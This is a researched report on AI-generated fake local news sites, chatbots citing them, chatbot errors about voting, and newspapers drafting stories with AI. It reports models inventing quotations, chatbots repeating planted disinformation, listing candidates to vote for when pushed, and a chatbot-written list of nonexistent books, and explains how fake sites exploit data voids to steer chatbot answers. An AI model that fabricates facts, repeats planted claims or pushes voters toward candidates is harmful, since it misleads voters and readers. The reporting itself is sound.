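The owner can then sell the domain. The Standard's administrators said they planned to do this, and that it was common in search engine optimization, the business of getting pages to rank higher. The buyer pays for the site's standing with search engines and may use the domain for a newsletter or something else.

Kevin DeLuca, a political economist at Yale, pointed out that a campaign or company could also pay such a site to run a favorable article. The site would not need regular readers, because the client only wants the article to appear when people search for a name or an issue.

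An invented reporter can also contact real people. In April 2026, someone calling himself Michael Chen, from a site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the email offered only a written interview with loaded questions and included a headline for the article before it had been written.

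Of these options, only advertising needs an audience. Many brands buy ads through automated exchanges without choosing the individual sites. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described a false story that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to withdraw as a sponsor. The story ran beside ads for Expedia, AT&T and several other well-known companies.

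Chapin's 17 sites would have earned very little from advertising. They had more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors a page. If advertising paid $5 per thousand page views and each visitor looked at one page, the whole network would have made $220, slightly more than its 17 domain names cost. Chapin said the experiment had not worked very well because search engines could distinguish his sites from the *New York Times*.

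A quicker way to gain standing is to buy an established news site. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on September 17 that Brown Brothers Media had bought struggling but legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-written articles under fake names. The company said its sites had 50 million page views a month, which would bring in $250,000 at the same assumed rate. Less than two weeks later, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). A local paper that closes can leave behind a web address that libraries, schools and other newspapers have linked to for twenty years. Those links could well make the address worth more to a buyer like this than to anyone who wants to cover the town.

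### National Today and Google's removal of its local section

National Today also had the advantage of an existing site. It belonged to TOP Agency, a public relations firm, according to a press release from AMPLIFY (2026), a competing agency with an obvious interest in the scandal. The site added a section of local news for places across the United States. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, found more than 850,000 of the section's URLs in Google's index and judged every article in it to be AI-generated. In GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*, he reports that the articles were appearing in Google News and in the Top Stories box above ordinary search results.

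In April 2026 the technology site Futurism investigated where National Today's articles came from. It went through a single day's output and gave up after finding over 300 examples of plagiarism, according to a summary by Dave's Computer Tips. The plagiarized outlets ranged from top newspapers to local newsrooms. At 300 articles a day, National Today would have needed nearly eight years to fill 850,000 pages, so its daily output was probably much higher.

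Google removed the section from its index soon after Futurism's article. Gabe concluded that Google had taken a manual action, a penalty an employee imposes after reviewing a site, for "scaled content abuse". *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished* (Bernstein, 2026) describes scaled content abuse as publishing large amounts of unoriginal content with little value to people searching.

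Google does not ban articles simply for being machine-written. In an earlier statement to 404 Media, it said that it ranks content by quality "rather than how it was produced", and that it treats automatically generated content as spam when the main purpose is to rank well. This distinction seems right, since a ban would also catch an honest summary of a council meeting. But the policy is harder to enforce than a ban, because a reviewer has to judge what a site is for.

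The penalty applied only to the local section, and the rest of National Today stayed in the search results. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), which concerns a related kind of spam, explains that the company can treat part of a site as a separate site. Owners receive a notice and can ask Google to reconsider. Google lifts the penalty if the site has stopped breaking the rules, according to its *Manual actions report*. Articles removed from the index stay online for anyone who has a link.

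The removal also affected chatbots. Gabe repeated a limited number of questions for which ChatGPT had previously cited National Today's local pages, and almost all the citations had disappeared. Before the removal, people who asked ChatGPT about their town could have received a link to National Today instead of the newspaper that had done the reporting. Schorsch feared the same thing in Florida, where he expected chatbots that learn from sham sites to give people "a copy of a copy of a copy".

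Gabe, an outside consultant, noticed the site's sudden rise in March while studying a Google update, and wondered how long it would last. This was before Futurism published, while Google was still promoting the articles. Bernstein, who sells search marketing, argues that the sites that get caught are disproportionately those a journalist or competitor happens to notice. Chapin's experience suggests that Google's automatic ranking holds back brand-new sites, but it evidently did not stop a large section on an established one.

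### A false resignation in Surrey and the wrong Enfield

A copied article is usually about as accurate as the original, but Surrey Speak, a British Columbia site with more than 10,000 Facebook followers, published a story that was entirely false. In February 2026 it reported that William Azaroff had resigned as executive director of OneCity, a Vancouver municipal party, over old tweets about race, Indigenous identity and politics. Azaroff had never held that position, had not resigned from anything and said he had not written the tweets. OneCity had just nominated him for mayor.

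The story appeared under the name "John N.", as did six others that day. Vescera (2026), in *Inside a Surrey ‘Local News’ Site Run by AI*, an article for the Investigative Journalism Foundation, found no sign that any of the site's writers was a real person. Azaroff thought the timing suspicious but doubted that an opponent would get the facts so obviously wrong. Dimitris Dimitriadis, NewsGuard's head of research, suspected that software had detected that the nomination was trending and generated a false story about it.

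His explanation is more likely, because the site garbled stories unrelated to the election. "John N." also reported that Amazon workers in Delta, near Surrey, had won a large raise through collective bargaining. In fact, they got a raise only because their union complained to a tribunal that Amazon had unfairly excluded them when it raised other workers' pay.

Surrey Speak illustrated a real robbery with an AI-generated image of an elderly woman fighting off her attacker. The victim's son said the woman was not his mother. The site also published an AI-generated portrait of a murder victim. It did not disclose that it used AI, although it began labeling some images after Vescera asked questions.

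Vescera found several apparent links between Surrey Speak and ADGTech, a technology company operating in Canada and India. An earlier version of the site had listed ADGTech's general email address and a phone number the company also used, and both the site and the company still gave the same Vancouver address. When Vescera phoned to ask about the site, Pankaj Sayal, an ADGTech director, said that the chief executive, Anuj Sayal, "is the one who looks after that". An ADGTech spokesman denied that the company operated, managed or had editorial control over Surrey Speak, and did not answer further questions about the links. Anuj Sayal did not respond. The evidence is considerable, but unlike in Chapin's case, nobody has admitted to running the site.

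Surrey Speak had no advertisements, only an email address for marketing inquiries. Dimitriadis explained that such sites can publish a great deal and wait for one article to go viral. Because the sites cost almost nothing to run, one viral article can pay for all the others. Under this model, a false story about a politician is worth as much as a true one with the same number of readers.

In Britain, a site called London News North reported that a school in Enfield was becoming apartments for seniors. The story was about Enfield, Connecticut, and appeared to come from *Greenwich Time*, a daily newspaper in that state. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026) describes how the trade publication Press Gazette discovered the mix-up while examining a group of AI-generated local sites. A sub-editor in north London would have wondered which school it was, and a current language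 model would very probably know which Enfield the article meant if asked. The likely fault was a program that searched for the place name and passed along whatever it found without checking the country.

### What NewsGuard's count measures

By March 2026 NewsGuard had identified 3,006 sites that it calls AI content farms, more than twice as many as a year before. It said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard counts a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-generated content without clearly disclosing it and looks as though people wrote the articles. Software from Pangram Labs, an AI-text detection company, finds candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false positives.

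NewsGuard's count covers sites on all subjects, including celebrities, health and business, and many of them have names like Times Business News. NewsGuard gives no total for local news, but says that 358 of the sites belong to a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The full count therefore doesn't show how many fake local papers there are, and comparing it with the number of newspapers that have closed would be misleading.

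The count is also a poor measure of how much these sites publish. National Today, with 850,000 pages, would have added one site to it, while Chapin's network, with about 3,500 pages, could have added 17. Prism labeled its personas, which might have kept its sites off the list.

The growth rate also calls for caution. If the total slightly more than doubled in a year, NewsGuard added about 125 sites a month on average, so 300 to 500 a month is a sharp acceleration. Some of it may reflect better detection, because NewsGuard published the figures when it launched a new automated system, which would also find sites that had existed for months. The company sells the resulting list to advertisers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Still, the cost of starting a site has fallen so far that rapid growth is plausible. At the stated pace, the count would have reached between 5,600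 and 7,400 by early December.

### Who can correct an article or be sued over it

A person who finds a mistake in a newspaper can phone the reporter, then the editor, and finally a lawyer, but an invented newsroom has no reporter or editor to phone. Vescera got no response from the phone number and email address that Surrey Speak listed. Surrey Speak removed the Azaroff story after ten days without a retraction or explanation, so readers who had believed it were not told that it was false.

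A byline can also lead readers to complain to the wrong person. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, investigated several sites that once had ties to real local papers, including the *Northeast Times* and the *South Philly Review*. On another of the sites, centraljersey.com, the author pages of at least three journalists included stories they had not written, according to an extract that Deck (2026) published at Nieman Lab. Those journalists could lose their reputations over articles they could not correct.

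Sometimes the people quoted are invented as well. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today quoted five people it presented as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, but EFF pointed out that none of them existed. The simplest way to test an article is normally to check a quotation with the person quoted, which is impossible when that person is invented.

In the United States, a plaintiff who doesn't know the publisher's name can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make the hosting company or domain registrar identify its customer. This takes money and time, and the records may show only a false name or a company abroad. The plaintiff usually can't instead sue the search engine or social network that spread the story, because American law largely protects them from liability for what others publish.

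Copyright owners have an easier option. A newspaper that doesn't know who runs a site can still send a takedown notice to the company hosting it, which has a strong legal incentive to remove the copied material. A photograph used without permission may come down within days, while a person falsely accused of posting racist tweets may have to go to court. The notice may not work, however, if software has reworded the whole article.

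False or copied stories are easier to challenge when a site has a visible owner. Newspapers that recognized their work on National Today had a company to write to. In Florida, identifying the owner took a professor, a podcast team and a state government reporter, and even they needed Chapin to admit it. Kelly McBride of Poynter told the Trib that the only way to deal with such a site was to find whoever "controls the keys". Azaroff was running for mayor of a large city, and the false story about him came down after a reporter started asking questions. A school principal in a county without reporters would have much more trouble getting that kind of help.

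## Political sites posing as local news in the 2026 midterms

The South Florida Standard and similar sites existed to make money or to change what people find when they search for a name. In October 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections, NPR reported on websites that also posed as local news outlets but promoted Democratic candidates in key House races. Their origin was unknown. ChatGPT cited them in its answers, while Google's products largely did not.

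Readers can't tell from the articles on a site like this who paid for it. Praise for a Democrat could come from the candidate's supporters, a consultant selling a technique, or an opponent who hopes the candidate will be blamed for using fake newspapers. Without knowing who owns the site, voters can't discount its coverage the way they would a campaign leaflet.

The difference between ChatGPT and Google is harder to explain, because ChatGPT mostly stopped citing National Today's local pages after Google removed them from its index. ChatGPT presumably also finds pages in other ways, or ranks what it finds differently. An owner who can't get a new site to rank well on Google, as Drew Chapin couldn't, may still reach people through a chatbot.

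### Partisan networks before language models

Supporters of both parties have run imitation local papers for years. The sites' nickname, "pink slime," is more than a decade old and comes from the ground beef industry. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) identified eight organizations behind most of the known sites, four leaning conservative and four leaning progressive. But the vast majority of the sites belonged to one of the eight, Metric Media, a conservative network that Axios traced to the media entrepreneur Brian Timpone.

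*Pink Slime*, a study from the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school, put the extended Metric Media network at more than 1,100 sites and found that most pink slime sites lacked locally reported content. Stories on the Metric Media sites usually had no byline, and many were out of date or labeled as press release submissions. The network also distributed its funders' messages through social media ads and printed mailers.

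In 2021 and 2022, political committees and nonprofits spent over $14 million on the network of nearly 1,300 sites, according to Columbia Journalism Review. That is about $11,000 per site over two years, enough to pay one reporter for perhaps three months.

The closest precedent for the sites NPR found is a network of 51 sites that promoted Democrats in the 2022 midterms. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described a common template across ten states, which placed slanted political stories among aggregated local news and short items about sports teams and attractions. The "About Us" pages named Local Report Inc., a company formed in Florida the year before. The mastheads mentioned the American Independent, a progressive outlet in Washington, and six of its writers had contributed to most or all of the sites.

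An operation like this does not need software. Six people could supply 51 sites because most of the content was the same everywhere. But they were real writers, so anyone who compared the bylines could see that the sites were connected. A language model can write both the football items and the attacks on an opponent, and the owner can put a different invented name on every site, so the bylines no longer reveal the connection.

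### Do fake local sites outnumber newspapers?

In June 2024, NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) reported that pink slime sites outnumbered daily newspapers in the United States, 1,265 to 1,213. It put the odds that a website claiming to cover local news was fake at "better than 50-50." People still repeat this claim, often in a stronger form. An AFP story, *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024), left out the word "daily" and compared the 1,265 sites with local newspapers in general.

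The figure of 1,213 includes only daily newspapers. It comes from the Medill Local News Initiative, which counted the papers still publishing at the end of September 2023. Medill also counted 4,792 weeklies, for a total of 6,005 papers, and 407 digital-only sites covering local news. When all of these are included, pink slime sites made up about one in six outlets, not counting the websites of local television and radio stations. Leaving out weeklies is especially misleading for rural counties, where the only paper is usually a weekly.

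The 50-50 odds would be wrong even if the count were complete, because people do not come across websites at random. A paper with 30,000 readers counts the same as a Metric Media site with almost none.

NewsGuard's earlier figures also suggest that the number of pink slime sites grew little. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, NewsGuard counted 1,202 pink slime sites and 1,230 dailies. The count of pink slime sites rose by only 63 over the next 19 months, and the 2024 figure included 64 sites from a newly discovered Russian-linked network. Without those sites, it would have been 1,201, one fewer than in 2022 and still below the number of dailies. American partisan networks apparently had no net growth in sites during this period, even though software made articles nearly free to write.

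NewsGuard had expected political sites posing as local news to outnumber daily newspapers by March 2023, even if no new sites appeared. It based this forecast on two newspapers closing each week, but that was the rate for all newspapers, most of which are weeklies.

Some outlets in the count also dispute their inclusion. States Newsroom covers state governments, names every individual donor who has given more than $1,000, and has been a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Its deputy director, Andrea Verykoukis, told Axios that NewsGuard's characterization "is wrong". Her objection seems justified, since an outlet that lists its donors is not hiding its sponsor, whatever its politics. Courier Newsroom, also on the list, is fairly open about its progressive aims and its backers, who include the billionaires Reid Hoffman and George Soros.

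The comparison does show how cheaply a few organizations can produce something that looks like an industry. Their choice of targets also shows where they see an advantage, with Axios finding that 45% of the sites targeted places in swing states. Illinois was among the most frequent targets, although it has not been close in a presidential election for decades, so some sponsors probably cared more about state and local politics. The claim is now out of date, though. Around 5,200 American newspapers remain, and the number of pink slime sites would have to quadruple to match them.

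### The Russian-linked papers and the chatbots

The 64 sites that made the difference in the count had names such as the Boston Times, the Miami Chronicle and the Flagstaff Post. They belonged to a group of 167 that NewsGuard linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. NewsGuard described the group as apparently the first to combine pink slime, AI and Russian disinformation.

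NewsGuard also tested in 2024 whether ten chatbots would repeat false stories from the network. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated the falsehood without a disclaimer and 29 repeated it with one, or 32% in total. This isn't the rate at which an ordinary voter would have been misled, because only a third of the prompts asked neutrally about a claim. Another third assumed the claim was true, and the rest asked the chatbot to help spread it. The prompts also dealt only with stories the network was known to have planted.

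The chatbots of 2026 appear considerably better at rejecting false claims. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six of them in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote five leading questions that assumed a false or disputed claim was true, for example about voting machines or noncitizen voters. The chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 4 of 300 answers in English and 7 of 300 in Spanish.

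This test does not replicate NewsGuard's, because it used different claims, many of which fact-checkers had already addressed at length. The chatbots did better on specific past allegations of fraud than on vaguer concerns. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues expected chatbots to do worse on new or very local falsehoods, the kind a fake local paper would publish.

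### Why a chatbot might cite a fake local paper

The same study seems at first to contradict what NPR found. In the chatbots' answers to ordinary questions about how to vote, government sources made up 60% of the citations and civic nonprofits another 25%, and none of the chatbots tended to cite partisan sites. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, drew 95% of its citations from government sources, the highest share of any model, yet ChatGPT was the chatbot that cited the imitation local sites in October.

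The type of question is the most likely explanation. Election officials publish the registration deadline, so a chatbot that searches for it will find their page. A chatbot asked to assess a candidate's record has no such official source and needs campaign material or news coverage, and in many places little news coverage is left.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about two candidates for county clerk, and the chatbot searches the web and writes an answer from a handful of pages. For a presidential candidate there would be thousands of pages, so one fake article would make little difference. For the county clerk, the chatbot may find an official list with both names, one campaign website and a Facebook page. A local paper would have added an interview with each candidate and a report on their debate. If the paper has closed and somebody has set up a fake local news site called the "County Courier",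 that site may be the only result that looks like independent reporting. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable material a data void.

Five southern Illinois counties had no local journalism during the 2026 campaign. Paddock Publications had closed more than a dozen newspapers in June, including one in the town of Anna, according to the Medill Local News Initiative.

A close House race gets more coverage than a race for county clerk because regional television and national political reporters follow it, but they mostly cover the polls and the advertising. Someone searching for what a candidate said at a hospital in the district could still find very few pages.

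Campaigns have also begun to write for chatbots. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reported on research by the marketing company Evertune for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. Chatbots mostly cited news coverage when they answered political questions, but the individual pages that did best were explainers, from both news outlets and partisan sources. In the Georgia Senate race, chatbots repeatedly drew on Jon Ossoff's campaign pages because they were detailed and clearly labeled. The study recommended that campaigns start a page with a problem, as voters do when they type a question.

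This is fine when a campaign does it under its own name. But the same advice would work for a fake newspaper, which also looks like the news coverage that chatbots favor. A reader who sees a link to Ossoff's website knows whose side it is on, but can't tell that from a link to the County Courier.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

Chatbots can also mislead voters. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the story, adds that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for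 instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. This kind of mistake is particularly bad because a voter who trusts it may not find out until it is too late to register.

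Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results from the ordinary web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. McQue ran a separate test of five chatbots for NPR, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pushed.

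De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 practical questions for each of their ten states and compared the models' answers with official sources. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest were basically right but left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late.

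Recent rule changes caused many of the chatbots' errors. In 2026, Arizona voters whose signature did not match the one on file had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, but five of the six chatbots gave the old limit of five business days. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th, not Tuesday the 10th. A voter who relied on the chatbots' answer and turned up on Monday would have been too late to have their ballot counted.

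The chatbots also did worse when a detail was part of a larger question. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still accept the ballot by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number and four explained the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule, and so doesn't ask about it, probably won't learn about it from a chatbot.

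Every model gave worse answers in Spanish. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, mainly because more of them omitted deadlines, exceptions or accepted forms of identification. One in six Spanish answers to the leading questions had no linked sources, compared with about 3% in English.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole, since the researchers chose states with changing or disputed rules. They also asked each question only once, and chatbots can answer differently the next time. They tested all the models except Meta's through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer versions.

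Other tests found error rates from zero to nearly half. States United's *AI and Elections* covered ChatGPT and Google AI, and CyberScoop reports that the error rate of both had fallen to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan by 2026. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides with error rates as high as 48%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error.

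Much of this spread comes from differences in what each test asked and what it counted as a failure. A registration deadline has one right answer on an official page, while a voter guide contains dozens of facts and counts as wrong if it gets any of them wrong. Even in the States United study, ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The chatbots are improving fastest on facts that officials publish in a standard form. They are much less reliable on who is running and what the candidates stand for, which voters traditionally learned from the local paper.

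OpenAI's main remedy has the same limit. The company's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now draws on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. This feature was live by October 20 and should prevent errors like the one about the Arizona deadline, but it doesn't help a voter who asks about a candidate and gets an answer based on a fake newspaper.

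### Audience and effect on votes

There is very little evidence on how many people saw the 2026 sites, and none that they changed the result of a race. Audience figures are scarce even for older networks. NewsGuard's *Just in time for the midterms* found two of the pro-Democratic sites from 2022 in Facebook's advertising records. One ad for the Pennsylvania Independent appeared on screens at least 150,000 times and cost no more than $3,000. One for the Arizona Independent appeared at least 200,000 times and cost up to $7,000. The sponsors therefore paid a few cents at most each time a headline appeared, but most people who see a headline don't read the article, and the same person may have seen the ad several times.

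Chatbots are a newer route, and their reach is uncertain. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from caucusai, describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to get political information from a chatbot. Young voters and voters of color were the most likely to do so. The study that NOTUS reported estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. Because 15% of registered voters is more than 25 million people, both numbers can be right only if most of them ask very rarely, about once every nine months on average.

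650,000 questions a week, spread evenly over the 435 House districts, come to about 1,500 per district. If a tenth of them concerned the House race and a fifth of those answers cited an imitation site, about 30 people a week would see it. Both fractions are guesses, and a close race would attract more questions than average. Even ten times as many people would matter only where a few hundred votes decided the result. The same number of answers could have more effect in a primary or a county election, where there are fewer voters and less information from other sources.

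Research on chatbots and voters in general is fairly reassuring. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, studied chatbot use in Britain around the 2024 general election. It estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In the institute's experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's knowledge of political issues about as much as searching the internet did. Those were national issues covered by plenty of reliable pages, so the experiments don't show what happens when a voter asks about a candidate whom no reporter has covered.

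## The Cleveland Plain Dealer and other established papers that use AI to write

Some long-established newspapers also publish machine-written articles. The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest paper, has used a large language model since January 2026 to turn some of its reporters' notes into stories for its website, cleveland.com. Unlike Nota or Prism, it has its own reporters, who collect facts for the model and check what it writes.

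### How the Cleveland rewrite desk works

Newspapers once had rewrite desks, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. Chris Quinn, who has led the Plain Dealer's newsroom since 2013, revived the idea with software. He advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and hired Joshua Newman, who had covered the University of Texas for a news site in Austin. Newman uses a version of ChatGPT provided by the paper's parent company, Advance Local, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

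A reporter gathers the facts and sends typed notes and quotations to Newman. Newman prompts the model to write a full draft, reviews it and returns it to the reporter, who checks it again before publication. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) gives the example of Hannah Drown, who grew up in Lorain County and now covers it. She sent the desk her notes on the possible repossession of 41 county sheriff's cruisers and got back a 600-word article. Drown said she still outlined her stories and decided what the news was.

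The reporter's final check is the most valuable step. Newman can compare the draft with the notes, but he wasn't there when the reporter took them. If the reporter wrote "sheriff not worried, thinks county will pay", the model may polish this and put it in quotation marks. Newman might assume the sheriff said it, but the reporter would probably remember that those weren't the sheriff's words.

The model makes mistakes most often in quotations, according to Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk. She told CJR that it sometimes makes things up, but that none of these errors had reached publication. That is encouraging, though the desk had been running for only about six weeks and Atassi is responsible for its success.

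Some of the desk's stories are simply rewritten press releases. When a reporter has done little more than forward a release or a meeting transcript, the byline adds "Advance Local Express Desk" to the reporter's name. Otherwise the reporter gets the only byline, even if software wrote the draft. The Washington Post also reports that a note at the bottom of AI-drafted articles tells readers that AI tools helped produce them and that staff reviewed them.

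Quinn compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers use without telling readers. The comparison is not very convincing, because Excel doesn't invent quotations. But the byline rule is useful because it lets readers see whether a person did much reporting, although many will assume that a reporter whose name appears alone wrote the article.

### Quinn's case for taking writing away from reporters

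The Plain Dealer had about 400 newsroom employees in the late 1990s and has 71 today. It closed most of its bureaus outside Cleveland more than a decade ago. Quinn wants the rewrite desk to restore some of the coverage those bureaus provided, so it mainly handles short, simple stories from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties. The paper later added Medina County, according to Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs*.

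Quinn complained in a column on February 14, 2026 that a recent graduate had withdrawn from a reporting fellowship on learning that it involved no writing. The jobs were "100 percent reporting", he wrote in a passage that the newsletter essay *AI Didn't Write This* quotes. He said that taking away the writing had given each reporter the equivalent of an extra workday a week, meant for things like inviting a mayor or police chief to coffee.

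A reporter who never has coffee with anyone is unlikely to hear that a contractor is the mayor's brother-in-law. Kennedy (2026), in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*, argues that AI outlets can't do what makes community journalism valuable, such as going to the farmers' market, organizing events and letting residents meet their reporters. Kennedy was criticizing sites without reporters, whereas Quinn's reporters should have more time for these activities if his plan works as he describes it.

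The paper also uses AI to find stories. One tool scans transcripts of school board meetings, and one of its alerts led Drown to report that a high school was overcrowded. She then wrote a longer feature on how rapid growth was transforming a small farming community and straining its services. This seems a better use of AI than drafting. A newsroom of 71 can't send someone to every school board meeting in several counties, and the software only pointed to a possible story, which a reporter then investigated.

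### Objections about skill, errors and jobs

Much of the reaction to the column was scornful. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the *Financial Times*, called Quinn's view "beyond dumb", and a HuffPost editor said he should resign. The American Press Institute praised his openness but said he had relied on anecdotes about journalism schools and hadn't explained how AI improved the journalism.

One serious objection is that reporters who don't write will get worse at reporting. *AI Didn't Write This*, by someone who has been a journalist since 1985, argues that AI takes away at least half the job. Writing is often how people discover what they don't know. A reporter trying to explain why the sheriff might lose 41 cars may realize that she never asked who had lent the money, and call back. A model given the same notes can write a paragraph that reads well without the answer, so nobody notices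 the gap.

This matters less for Drown, who has written many stories and can plan one in her head, than for a new graduate. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to graduates so they learn what makes a good story. They would learn something from correcting drafts all day, but they would work from other people's notes and might rarely meet a source.

Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, told The Washington Post that AI is poor at judging whether a source is credible, what matters to a particular community and what a story's main point should be. He worried that readers would learn what had happened but not why it mattered. Quinn replied that this was why he had a person direct the software, and why people still did most of the writing on in-depth stories, "at least for now", as the Post put it. Gina Chua, who runs a journalism center at the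 City University of New York, thought AI could write simple stories adequately, particularly if a person checked them.

Staff members also disagreed with Quinn about how carefully the paper checked AI drafts. Four current and former journalists, all anonymous, said the growing use of AI had hurt quality and morale. One said Quinn had encouraged "unfettered use" of ChatGPT in 2025 and that the resulting stories had few safeguards. Quinn answered that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft.

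Both accounts could be true, because a review can take two minutes or an hour. Reporters in the outlying counties are expected to file four stories a day with AI's help. If each of the four counties had one reporter and every story went through Newman, he would have 16 drafts a day, or half an hour for each in an eight-hour day. Jorge Rodríguez, who worked alone at Nota, had a target of 10 to 15 a day. Newman's position is much better because each draft also goes back to a reporter who knows the story, though that reporter has three others to file.

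One journalist objected to Quinn's suggestion that AI could take over transcribing, proofreading and copyediting. "That 'busy work' used to be someone else's job," the journalist said. Another was surprised to be criticized in an annual review for not using AI enough. Quinn said AI was helping the paper's finances and allowing it to keep staff while other newspapers were shrinking.

By April 2026 cleveland.com was also publishing AI-generated videos. Poynter described one in which a talking building with googly eyes discussed a baseball player's marriage proposal, and another in which animated versions of Quinn and his content director chatted about the legal age for marriage. Neither video had an AI label. Quinn defended them on X, saying the paper lacked the resources to make them any other way. That may be true, but it differs from his February argument that the rewrite desk frees reporters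 for work only people can do. The videos mostly add to what the paper publishes.

### Newsquest's AI-assisted reporters

Newsquest, a large British publisher of local papers, has done this for longer and on a larger scale. It appointed its first AI-assisted reporter, Erin Gaskell, at the *Hexham Courant* in June 2023. It had seven such reporters by the end of that year and 36 by spring 2025, according to Press Gazette. In early 2026 it advertised two new posts covering Oxfordshire, Buckinghamshire and Berkshire, so the current total may well be higher.

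These reporters paste a press release into software that turns it into a news story, then check the facts and quotations. This should catch anything the model has added, but not a false statement in the press release. A Plain Dealer story based on a reporter's interviews might at least include someone who disagrees with the official version.

British papers were rewriting press releases by hand long before they had AI tools. Joshi Herrmann, who founded the Manchester news outlet The Mill in 2020, recalls in its article *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* that reporters at the *Manchester Evening News* were being asked to write 14 stories in a day. They had to rely on press releases and had no chance to go out and report. Software that takes over this work removes one of the least rewarding parts of the job. Gannett's papers near Boston use a similar tool, Espresso, to write articles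 from community announcements (GBH, 2025).

Newsquest makes much the same case as Quinn. AOP's *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, an awards entry describing the scheme, says that press releases kept the company's 600-plus journalists at their desks. HoldtheFrontPage's *Regional publisher creates role to expand use of AI in newsrooms* reports that the union was worried about jobs from the start, but Newsquest insisted that AI would not replace journalists.

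Newsquest's best example comes from Hexham. In September 2023 someone cut down the Sycamore Gap tree, a famous landmark on Hadrian's Wall. Maher reports in *How Newsquest and its seven AI-assisted reporters are using ChatGPT* that, according to chief executive Henry Faure Walker, the AI-assisted reporter could more or less fill the paper for a week while a colleague investigated the story and made videos. This plausibly helped, since a small paper with one huge story still has to fill its other pages. But most weeks in Hexham don't bring a story that big, and the paper had also gained a reporter, which may explain some of the benefit.

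Herrmann argues that The Mill could publish many more stories if it hired AI-assisted reporters, but couldn't produce its investigations that way. One investigation, into the University of Greater Manchester, depended on meeting sources in person and winning their trust, and led to a fraud inquiry and the suspension of the vice chancellor. Newsquest says its AI-assisted reporters free others for this kind of work, so the disagreement is about whether those other reporters actually get to do it.

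### A reading list of books that did not exist

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list that recommended nonexistent books attributed to real authors, the first being Isabel Allende's *Tidewater Dreams*. The list appeared in a supplement called "Heat Index", which also quoted experts who did not exist. King Features, a syndication service owned by Hearst, had supplied it to both papers, according to IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*. A freelancer had used a chatbot to write the list.

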